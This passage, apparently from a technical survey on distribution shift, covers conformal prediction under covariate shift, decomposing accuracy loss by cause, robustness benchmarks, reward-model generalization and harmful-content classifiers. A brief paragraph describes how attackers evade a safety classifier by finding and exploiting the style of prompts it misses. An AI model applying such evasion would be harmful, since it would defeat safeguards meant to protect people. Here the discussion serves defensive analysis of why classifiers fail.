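| Shifted | Weights from random forests | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits for weighted calibration under shift than for unweighted calibration on unshifted data. The unweighted method varied just as much when it used only as many examples as the weighted method's effective sample size. Estimated weights gave good results in a favourable case, with only five features and a true ratio whose logarithm was linear, as logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes gave an input a 100% probability of coming from the test set, which implies an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues clipped the probabilities to between 1% and 99%.

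*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) later reused these data to pick out loud wing sections under a stronger shift. Its weighted procedures with safeguards kept the rate of false selections within the limit, but several unweighted ones did not. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) repeated the original design with a different calibration method, whose coverage stayed closer to 90% with intervals of similar width.

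### Coverage is an average

The guarantee applies to the test population as a whole, not to each input. In the two-group example, the threshold of 17.8 covers everyone in group A and 89% of group B. With numerical labels and continuous inputs, a method that guaranteed 90% coverage at almost every input, for every distribution, would have to return intervals of infinite expected length. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs of this by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

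Coverage for a few known groups is easier. Calibrating each group separately gives thresholds of 9 for A and 18 for B in the example. Each group then has 90% coverage, and so does every mixture of the two, without any weights. Between these extremes, *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) bounds how far coverage departs from the target on average when it is measured separately for different values of a chosen summary of the input. Under covariate shift, the bound has an extra term that depends on the density ratio of that summary.

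Coverage also doesn't measure the size of the sets or the accuracy of the informative ones. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a method returns both for nine inputs in ten and a single wrong label for the tenth. Its coverage is 90%, but all of its single-label sets are wrong.

### When the learner has to estimate the ratio

If the estimated weights ŵ average 1, coverage falls at most ½·E_P|ŵ − w| below the target. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, credits this bound to Lei and Candès. In the earlier example, the estimated weights are 0.44 for group A and 6 for group B, while the true weights are 1/9 and 9. The average absolute error is 0.6, so the bound guarantees only 60% coverage, 30 points below the 90% target. The threshold computed with the estimated weights would be 16.7, which covers 85% of Q.

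The learner cannot calculate the loss because it doesn't know w. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, proved that prediction sets with a finite-sample coverage guarantee are uninformative when the shift is unknown. This fits the earlier result that a learner with few samples from a large set of inputs cannot tell whether P and Q overlap. Qiu and coauthors therefore settled for an asymptotic guarantee. Their method, PredSet-1Step, reached its target coverage in several experiments and on data about HIV risk from a South African cohort.

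The coverage of a threshold is an average under Q, so the doubly robust correction for such averages applies here too. The pilot model now estimates, for each input, the probability that the score falls below the threshold. Suppose it estimates that a threshold of 17.8 covers all of group A but only 80% of group B, whose true coverage is 89%. The pilot model alone then gives an estimated coverage of 82% under Q. With the weights of 0.44 and 6, the correction raises this estimate to 87%, closer to the true 90%.

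The learner can repeat the calculation for every threshold and choose the smallest that seems to reach the target. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) presents two such algorithms. One splits the data between fitting and calibration, and the other uses all the data for both steps. Each reaches the target coverage in the limit, though the second requires additional regularity conditions.

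A better score can also protect against bad weights. Suppose a model estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles of y for each x, and the score is the distance from y to the nearest edge of this band, with a negative sign if y is inside. If the quantiles are accurate, 90% of the scores are at most zero at every x. Any weighting then gives a threshold of about zero, so coverage is close to 90% even if the weights are wrong. If the weights are accurate but the quantiles are not, the usual argument still gives coverage close to 90%. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020) uses this double robustness to predict how a person would respond to a treatment.

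### Guarantees for the calibration set in hand

The 90% in a conformal guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the learner might have drawn. With continuous scores, no shift and a large sample, about half of these sets give a threshold that covers less than 90%. A hospital has only one calibration set and may want confidence that the threshold from that set covers at least 90%.

Pournaderi derives such a guarantee for weighted thresholds when the density ratio is known and bounded. The proof uses the fact that coverage can fall short by a margin γ only if the threshold is below one fixed quantile of the test scores. Whether this happens depends on a single sum of independent, bounded terms, and standard inequalities limit how far such a sum can be from its mean. In the two-group example with a 90% target, the error rate is, with 95% confidence, at most 21.4% for 1,000 calibration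 examples and at most 12.6% for 10,000. A learner that needs an error rate of at most 10% can set a coverage target above 90%.

The size of this margin depends on the average density ratio over the share α of test inputs where the ratio is largest. Suppose a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the training population to 1% of the test population and nothing else changes. The largest ratio is 21, but for α = 5% the average is only 5.2, because most of the 5% of test inputs with the largest ratios lie outside the subgroup. The effective size of the calibration set is then about a fifth of its actual size, rather than a twenty-first. Using the average doesn't help in the two-group example, since the ratio is 9 on nine tenths of Q. Some loss is unavoidable, because a lower bound shows that for any threshold rule, some distribution of scores makes coverage fluctuate by an amount that grows with the square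 root of the mean squared weight.

Park and colleagues instead keep each calibration example with probability w(x)/M, where M is the largest value of the ratio w(x). The kept examples follow the test distribution, so ordinary methods apply. But this keeps only about one example in M, or 5% in the subgroup example, and because the selection is random, two analysts with the same data can get different prediction sets.

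Some users want to limit an error other than missed coverage. For example, a bank may want to flag at most 1% of honest transactions as fraud while missing as little fraud as possible. The learn then test framework handles such cases. For each candidate threshold, it uses calibration data to test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit, and it keeps only the thresholds for which it rejects that hypothesis. Almeida, Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift*, extended this to covariate shift by multiplying each calibration loss by w(x), which makes its average equal to the test risk. On a synthetic fraud task and an image task, their method was less conservative than rejection-sampling baselines, missing fewer frauds and producing smaller prediction sets.

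### Sets for every distribution in a ball

A learner with no inputs from Q cannot estimate the weights. Cauchois and colleagues instead guarantee coverage for every test distribution in an f-divergence ball around P. These distributions may differ from P in the labelling rule as well as in the inputs, so the guarantee does not assume covariate shift.

The worst case is easy to compute because a set either contains the true label or misses it. As with classification errors in DRO, the adversary therefore needs only two weights. If a threshold covers a share β of P and the ball has Pearson radius δ, the lowest coverage the adversary can reach is

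β − √(δ·β(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. The learner chooses β so that the result equals 1 − α, then takes the ordinary β-quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction for the sample size. For a 90% target, β is 96.1% when δ = 0.1 and 99.2% when δ = 1.

In the two-group example, the actual divergence is 7.1, which requires β = 99.86%. At that level, the learner needs about 730 calibration examples to get a finite threshold. With unlimited data, the threshold is 19.7 and covers 98.8% of Q, compared with a threshold of 17.8 when the weights are known. The difference is small only because errors in this example cannot exceed 20. With a long tail of rare, large errors, the 99.86% quantile could be many times larger than the threshold the learner needs.

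If the learner had chosen δ = 0.1, the formula would guarantee only 45% coverage for the actual shift. But the threshold of 12.2 would cover 65%, because Q puts less weight on the uncovered examples than the worst distribution at that distance does.

Cauchois and colleagues suggest choosing the radius by looking for trouble within the calibration data. One of their procedures works as follows.

1. On half of the calibration data, fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the input. Its coefficients give a direction in which errors tend to grow.
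2. On the other half, consider slices of the input space along that direction that contain at least a chosen share of the data.
3. Find the smallest threshold that covers 90% of every such slice, and use the radius that corresponds to it.

The reasoning is that future data may shift at least as much as existing subpopulations differ from one another. Cauchois and colleagues call the method heuristic, and their proof that it finds the worst direction requires strong assumptions. A new hospital could also differ from the old one in a way not seen in any subset of the old data.

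### Gradual drift

When data arrive over time, recent examples usually resemble the next one more than old examples do. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the user assign a weight v_i between 0 and 1 to each calibration example in advance, and a weight of 1 to the test point. For independent examples, coverage falls short of the target by at most

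2·Σ v_i·TV(i) / (1 + Σ v_i),

where TV(i) is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration example i and that of the test example.

Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.01 percentage points a day and the user has one example from each of the last 1,000 days. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to 10 points. If each day's weight is 1% smaller than the next day's, coverage could fall by up to 2 points, but the effective sample size drops to about 200.

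Unlike density ratios, these weights must be chosen without using the data, and the user needs only a rough idea of which examples to trust. If the distribution has not changed, any choice of weights keeps the full coverage. Weighted conformal prediction with a wrong density ratio has no such guarantee. On records of electricity use in Australia, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below its 90% target over a long stretch, while the coverage of a version with weights fixed in advance stayed close to the target.

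A sharper form of the bound compares only the scores, so changes in features that don't affect the model's errors don't loosen it. Neither form helps much after a large, sudden shift. In the two-group example, the total variation distance between P and Q is 0.8 for the inputs and 0.4 for the scores. The score-based bound still allows a coverage loss of about 80 percentage points, while the actual loss is 38.

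### Correcting the threshold from past mistakes

If the true label becomes known after each prediction, the learner can adjust without modelling the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a level α_t that changes after every prediction:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ·(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. For α = 10% and their step size γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.05 points. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

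Their guarantee holds for any sequence of examples, even one chosen by an adversary. If α_t falls below zero, the method returns every possible label, so it cannot miss, and the level rises again. If α_t rises above 1, it returns an empty set and must miss. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since its total change is γ times the sum of all the differences α − err_t, that sum cannot grow without limit. Over T predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

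(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

With the values above and α₁ = 10%, this is 18 points after 1,000 predictions and 1.8 points after 10,000.

Suppose the population in the two-group example switches suddenly from P to Q, and the learner keeps a large calibration set from P. Coverage drops to 52%, so the miss rate exceeds its target and α_t falls. Ignoring random fluctuations, coverage returns to 85% after about 70 labelled test examples. A larger γ would shorten the delay but make the size of the sets less stable.

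Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock market volatility, refitting the model each day to about five years of data. They measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days. With a fixed level, coverage moved far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, it stayed within the range that chance would produce. They examined 12 stocks and show results for four, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them. They report that the adaptive method worked well on all 12.

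*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage over the whole stream as a weaker guarantee for arbitrary, unknown shifts. A forecaster could meet it at the 90% level by returning every possible value on nine days out of ten and an empty set on the tenth. The misses may cluster just after a change, when a correct answer could matter most.

The method also depends on quick feedback. A volatility forecaster learns the true value within a day, but a clinic that predicts five-year survival could wait up to five years to learn whether its first prediction set contained the true outcome.

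## What measurements show about real changes of distribution

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the labelling rule stays the same while the inputs change, but a drop in accuracy does not show whether the rule stayed the same. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) mentions Epic's sepsis warning system, which hundreds of American hospitals use. It performed much worse in practice than the company had claimed. The hospitals may have had different patients, or similar patients may have had different outcomes. Reweighting might help in the first case but not in the second.

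### Splitting a loss by its cause

Cai and colleagues propose a way to separate the two causes. Let r_P(x) be a model's average loss on inputs equal to x under the training rule, and r_Q(x) its average loss there under the test rule. Comparing the two makes sense only at inputs that both distributions produce. The method therefore introduces a shared distribution S, whose density is proportional to p(x)·q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). It is high where P and Q are both dense and low where either is sparse. The change in risk from P to Q is then the sum of three differences:

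1. E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P] is the effect of moving from P's inputs to the shared ones. It is large if Q has more of the inputs on which the model already did badly.
2. E_S[r_Q] − E_S[r_P] is the effect of changing the rule while the inputs stay the same.
3. E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q] is the effect of moving on to Q's inputs. It is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

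Suppose the rule in the two-group example also changes, so that model 1's error on group B rises from 30% to 40% at test time. The product of the two densities is the same for both groups, so S is half A and half B.

| Inputs from | Labelling rule | Error of model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| P | Training | 4.8% |
| S | Training | 16.0% |
| S | Test | 21.0% |
| Q | Test | 36.2% |

The error rises by 31.4 points. Changed inputs account for 26.4 of those points (11.2 + 15.2), and the changed rule accounts for the other 5.0, or 16% of the increase.

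That percentage depends on which distribution one uses to measure the effect of the rule. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a simpler two-part split that measures this effect on Q. Under this split, the inputs account for 22.4 points in the example and the rule for 9.0, or 29% of the same loss. The simpler split also needs r_P at every input from Q, which the training data cannot supply where P and Q do not overlap.

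To estimate the averages over S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs, as in density ratio estimation. With equal numbers of both, each training example gets a weight proportional to c(x), the probability that it came from the test set, and each test example gets a weight proportional to 1 − c(x). Neither probability can exceed 1, so these weights are much more stable than density ratios. In the two-group example, 1,000 training examples have an effective sample size of 360 under these weights, compared with 123 under full importance weighting.

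The method needs labelled examples from Q, because r_Q depends on test labels. Cai and colleagues intend it for users with enough labelled examples to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one. They tested it on the task of predicting from census data whether a person had a job. They knew or had constructed the cause of each shift, so they could check whether the method identified it.

| Training data | Test data | Main cause found | Remedy | Test accuracy |
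|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, no record of education | Maryland | Changed rule | Add education as a feature | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | General population | Inputs rare or absent in training | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | General population | Inputs in the wrong proportions | Reweight | 69% → 80% |

The first row shows how a change in inputs can look like a change in the rule. People in Maryland are more educated on average, and education affects employment. If the data omit education, people with the same recorded features have different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education to the data turns much of this difference into a covariate shift.

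### How often the rule changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this split to tabular data (rows and columns, such as census records). Their testbed, WhyShift, uses three census tasks and two traffic datasets, with shifts between places or years. They trained 22 algorithms with 200 settings each. To attribute the losses, they used the best version of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The table lists the seven pairs they selected to represent different kinds of shift.

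| Training → test data | Task | Loss of accuracy | Share from the changed rule | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City → Bogotá | Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| California → Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi → Hawaii | Recent change of address | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska → Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
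| California → Oregon | Severe road accident | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York, 2010 → 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger → older Californians | Income above $50,000 | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column measures how closely test accuracy follows training-distribution accuracy across the trained models. Liu and colleagues simulated the shift in the last row by changing the age mix, because they had found so few natural shifts in which the inputs were the main cause.

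The paper's main finding concerns pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these, the changed rule accounted for more than half of the loss, and in 70.2% for more than 60% of it. The introduction gives a figure of 80% for pairs in which the rule was the primary cause. It also puts the number of pairs with a loss above 8 points at 169, but this seems to be the number of all pairs in the seven settings. One of those pairs, New York from 2010 to 2017, lost only 6.4 points, and no whole number of pairs out of 169 rounds to 87.2% or 70.2%.

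Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features explain most of these changes. They tested this idea on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. A search for the people whose predicted incomes differed most between the two places pointed to graduates in management, business and education, whose work depends on communication. Because the main language is English in California and Spanish in Puerto Rico, they added each person's English proficiency from the census. XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%. The same feature brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, so a variable that helps with one shift may not help with another.

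These shares do not hold for every kind of data. When people label a photograph, they usually see the same picture that the classifier receives, so the input contains most of what determines the label. Liu and colleagues therefore expect fewer changes of rule in vision and language. The shares also depend on which tabular datasets are chosen. On five older benchmarks, they trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. It did almost as well as a model trained on the smallest group, which suggests that the rule was largely the same for both groups. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* provides 15 more tasks from fields such as finance, education and healthcare.

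### Robust training compared with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares methods for domain generalization, where a learner has labelled data from several sources and must do well on a new one. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each with several domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The paper tests ERM against eight alternatives, including group DRO and methods that look for features common to all domains. Each run held out one domain for testing and trained on the rest. The full comparison required training 45,900 neural networks.

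They also compared three ways of choosing a method's settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Labelled data from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average accuracy by a full percentage point. ERM with a large network, careful tuning and randomly altered training images also outperformed the best published results on four of the datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the other methods might improve with the same techniques.

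On a dataset of coloured digits, the advantage of invariant risk minimization (IRM) over ERM depended on how settings were chosen. The link between colour and label changes from one domain to the next, so this is not a covariate shift. IRM looks for features whose best classifier is the same in every domain. It reached 70.2%, against 58.5% for ERM, when labels from the test domain guided the choice of settings. With held-out data from the training domains, which requires no test labels, both methods stayed near 52%.

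*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets from real applications. In one, a classifier learns to detect tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. The paper compares ERM with IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which penalizes differences between the feature distributions of the training domains. The next table shows test accuracy on five of the datasets. The first column of figures gives ERM's accuracy without the shift, or its average accuracy where the test measures accuracy on the worst-off groups or users.

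| Dataset | Reference | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% | 59.5% | 64.2% | 68.4% |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% | 65.6% | 66.3% | 70.0% |
| Land use from satellites, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| Product reviews, 10th percentile of users | 71.9% | 53.8% | 52.9% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Code completion, new repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 64.3% | 65.9% |

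On eight of the ten datasets, none of the three methods improved on ERM. The clear exception was the toxic comments dataset, where the worst group was a minority that also appeared in the training data. Group DRO is designed for this situation, as its earlier experiments also suggest. CORAL and IRM also improved on ERM there, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their implementation, which sampled the minority more often.

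WILDS cannot show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with large losses. They rejected several real shifts that caused only small losses, including new locations for detecting objects from cars and new users in restaurant and business reviews.

Where they could, Koh and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of data from P and Q and compared it, on Q alone, with the model trained on P. Comparing one model's accuracy on P with its accuracy on Q can exaggerate the effect of the shift. For example, if wheat grows more densely in the test region, the heads of wheat are harder for any model to count there. The comparison can also understate the effect, as the straight line fitted to y = x² showed.

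Neither benchmark gave the learners unlabelled inputs from the test domain, so the results provide little evidence about reweighting, PQ learning or weighted prediction sets. Cai and colleagues did examine one method that uses such inputs, on the satellite images from WILDS. It trains a network whose features make training and test images hard to tell apart. The loss due to changed features shrank, as intended, but the loss due to a changed link between features and labels grew, and the network did no better than ERM on the test images. This is a real case of the danger in aligning distributions that the mismatched cats and dogs illustrated.

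*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the WhyShift study as revised in August 2025, extends the comparison to newer methods and now covers 8 tabular datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. In its tests, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of settings affected performance more than the shift family or its radius did.

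One reason may be that the worst distribution in a convenient family looks unlike any real one. Namkoong's slides on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, compare the worst case for a model trained in California with data from other states and find that they differ. When the researchers trained tree-based models on such a worst-case distribution, the lowest accuracy across 50 states improved on one task, but overall accuracy fell a lot. DRO is designed to make this trade-off, but a user who cares mainly about typical states would reject it.

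Namkoong summarizes the evidence on image classifiers as showing that larger training sets made models more robust and changes to the algorithm did not. Large pretrained models fit this pattern, but they also make covariate shift harder to define. If a model learned from a vast collection of web images, sketches may already be part of the training distribution P. Heng and Soh, whose abstention scores improved results for CLIP and EVA, count any change in inputs as covariate shift if the set of possible labels stays the same. They argue that most practical shifts for models like CLIP are of this kind, because users can choose the labels to suit the task. But p(y|x) can change even if the set of labels does not, so their definition includes shifts that the theory of covariate shift excludes.

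### Accuracy on the line

On many benchmarks, the models that do best on P also do best on Q, and a plot of one accuracy against the other is close to a straight line. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) describes this pattern, known as accuracy on the line, and names the tumour data from WILDS and the question-answering dataset SearchQA as exceptions. Where the pattern holds, accuracy still falls under the shift, but a developer can choose between models without labels from Q.

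Covariate shift does not imply this pattern. In the original two-group example, the rule stays fixed, yet the model that does better on P does worse on Q. The pattern comes from the models people usually train, whose errors in different groups tend to rise and fall together.

The R² column in the WhyShift table shows how much the pattern varies. An R² of 1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a line. The two shifts caused mainly by changed inputs have the highest values, 0.75 and 0.84, and the other five range from 0.04 to 0.51. Among those five, however, a larger share from the changed rule does not go with a lower R². The taxi data have both the largest share and the highest R².

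*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes conditions under which the relation can even reverse. Suppose some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain many irrelevant features. A flexible model can use those features to fit the wrong labels. This may do little harm on P, but if the irrelevant features vary more under Q, they can distort many predictions there. Models that fit P better may then do worse on Q. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error on Q for linear classifiers under such conditions.

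A related observation can be used to estimate test accuracy without test labels. Two models agree on an input if they predict the same label for it, so measuring agreement doesn't require the true labels. When models' accuracies on P and Q lie on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of models tend to lie on the same line, and when the accuracies don't lie on a line, the agreement rates don't either. Suppose one pair agrees on 95% of inputs from P and 85% from Q, and another pair agrees on 85% and 65%. The line through these two points has a slope of 2 and predicts 75% accuracy on Q for a model with 90% accuracy on P.

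This can only be an empirical regularity. In the earlier impossibility argument, the rules f and g produce identical unlabelled test data, so any set of models has the same agreement rates under both, but the accuracy of a model that predicts with f differs by 80 points depending on which rule generates the labels.

### Reward models

AI safety researchers were concerned about shifted inputs before today's language models existed. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, listed robustness to distributional shift among five research problems. One of its examples was a cleaning robot whose habits are harmless in the office where it learned them but may be dangerous on a factory floor.

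Language models depend on several smaller classifiers that have the same problem. One of these, the reward model, scores responses as people would, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Its training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. As the language model learns, its responses change, so using the reward model can move Q away from P.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy in the usual way, as the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Ties count half, so random scores give 50% on average. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports an experiment in which a reward model had 72.3% accuracy on familiar prompts and responses. Accuracy was 70.3% with prompts translated into other languages and 65.7% with some words in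 the responses replaced by random ones. The random words removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance.

The second test may not be a pure covariate shift. If random words spoil the preferred response, people might no longer prefer it, and a test that keeps the old label would count a correct answer as a mistake. The Wasserstein adversary, which moves an input but keeps its label, had the same problem. The survey also cites a more natural test, with responses from a different language model. Implicit reward models, which derive their scores from a language model's own probabilities, generalized worse than explicit ones in this test, and their accuracy fell by up to 7%.

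Larger drops appear between datasets. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models for tasks that combine images and text. Accuracy averaged 91.4% when training and test data came from the same dataset and 68.1% when they came from different ones. Models trained on one of the datasets, POVID, scored 100% on new examples from it and as little as 47.8% on other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. The paper attributes the drops to shortcuts that use only the text or only the image. Such a shortcut can be perfectly reliable within one dataset, so held-out data from P would not expose it.

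People's preferences also differ, and whether this breaks the covariate shift assumption depends on what the prompt contains. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models on prompts that state a preference. Each test item starts with four responses in different styles. For each response, a language model then writes a prompt that calls for that style. For a question about armed robbery, a terse, formal answer is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a casual, wordy one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which makes 12 prompts per item.

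One recent model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, ranked 70.0% of the pairs correctly on average and 73.2% in the safety category. Of two models based on Llama 3.1, the older-generation one ranked 64.7% correctly and the newer one 68.0%. These figures measure accuracy on unusual prompts, not how much accuracy dropped. They still leave much room for improvement, because each prompt contains the information needed to choose.

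If the prompt does not mention the user's preference, the same pair of responses can have different correct labels for different users. A change in the mix of users then changes p(y|x), just as a missing record of education did in the census data. *Omitted variable bias in language models under distribution shift* (2026) addresses this problem by assuming a limit on how strongly the missing variables matter and deriving a bound on worst-case performance. It reports that training with these bounds improved results on shifted data compared with standard adjustments.

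Reward models can also generalize well. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes one that receives a reference answer along with the response and decides whether they match. A language model trained with this reward model on two datasets outside the reward model's own training data still did significantly better than one trained with a rule-based check. This evidence is indirect because it measures the language model's performance, not the reward model's accuracy. One possible explanation is that a reference answer supplies most of the information that determines the label, so the relation between input and label can't change much between subjects.

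### Classifiers for harmful content

The toxic comment task in WILDS comes closest to that of a classifier that guards a language model. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had high average accuracy on this task but did badly on the worst group. Even when trained with group DRO, it misclassified three in ten of that group's comments.

Covariate shift is a reasonable description of changes in the prompts that a classifier screens if a fixed written policy defines what is harmful and the prompt contains everything the policy refers to. A forbidden request remains forbidden in a new language or inside a fictional story, even if the training data contain no such prompts. The true rule has not changed, but the classifier may have learned a cruder rule that happened to fit P.

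Two kinds of change are not covariate shifts. First, the company may revise its policy, for instance by banning a topic it used to allow, which makes some old labels wrong. Second, the label may depend on something outside the prompt. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine may be routine from a nurse but alarming from someone who has just mentioned suicide. If the classifier receives only the latest message, a change in who sends such questions changes how it should label them. Including the earlier conversation in the input can make the change a covariate shift again.

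People who want to evade a classifier pose a harder problem than any of the benchmarks above, because they choose Q after observing how the classifier behaves. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful prompts from P. If those misses share a recognizable style, an attacker who discovers it can send only prompts of that kind, and the miss rate rises to 100%. The density ratio is then 100, far beyond the radius most users of worst-case training would consider. Accuracy under natural shifts, such as new topics or new groups of users, is therefore weak evidence of accuracy under attack.

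### Checks in practice

Waiting for a model to fail can be expensive. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an American online retailer that used a model to identify customers about to leave. The true outcomes, which became known only months later, showed that the model had done much worse on new customers from a marketing campaign.

Checking the overlap between P and Q requires no labels. The domain classifier used to estimate density ratios can also check overlap when evaluated on held-out inputs. If it confidently classifies many test inputs as coming from Q, the training data contain little information about those inputs. The training data are most useful for inputs that the classifier cannot classify confidently.

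The result depends on the features the domain classifier receives. Photographs from two hospitals may differ in resolution or in text burned into the corner, and the classifier can then separate them perfectly even if the patients are alike. Cai and colleagues suggest using only some of the features, or the prediction model's internal features, instead of the raw input. But as their satellite example showed, similar features do not guarantee similar labels, so this check cannot replace test labels.

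A small labelled sample from Q addresses both problems. With 200 random test inputs and an error of about 12%, the estimate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. Comparing errors on similar inputs can also reveal a change in the rule. In the modified two-group example, about 180 of the 200 inputs would come from group B. An error of 40% there would have a standard error of 3.7 points, so it would usually be distinguishable from the expected 30% if the training data had established that figure accurately.

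A small change in average error can hide a large increase in a subgroup. If the error rises by 20 percentage points only in a subgroup that makes up 5% of Q, the overall error rises by one point. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore proposes searching for affected subgroups and then for the variables responsible. The user chooses in advance the smallest subgroup and the smallest change worth finding, so that the search doesn't report trivial differences.

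The same labels can help improve the model. In the WhyShift experiments, choosing settings with labelled test data substantially improved both DRO and tree-based methods, whereas three selection rules that used only training-distribution data gave similar results to one another. Liu and colleagues also added 250 labelled people from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. This helped more when the 250 came from the subgroup with the largest change in the rule than when they came from the whole population. Labels used for training or tuning cannot also give an unbiased estimate of the final error, so a careful user sets some aside for testing.

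We can monitor a selective classifier's rejection rate after deployment to detect changes in the inputs. If it rejects 2% of inputs from P, we would expect about 20 rejections among 1,000 new inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so 40 would be strong evidence that the inputs had changed. It would not establish that the accepted answers had become worse. They can also become worse while the rate stays steady, because the rule that labels inputs can change without the inputs changing.

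*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives a reason for caution about such signals. The study trained 50 versions of a classifier on each of four sets of radar images. It then compared each version's accuracy with the share of test images that were familiar, meaning close to training examples in the network's internal features. The two were significantly correlated on only one of the four sets, where the correlation was at most 0.36, so familiarity explained no more than about 13% of the variation in accuracy. The study compared versions of a model rather than one model's results from week to week, so it tests monitoring only indirectly.

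Labelling rejected inputs may reveal a new disease or a new style of attack, but it doesn't measure the errors among accepted inputs. A user can estimate that error rate by also labelling a small random sample of accepted inputs each week.
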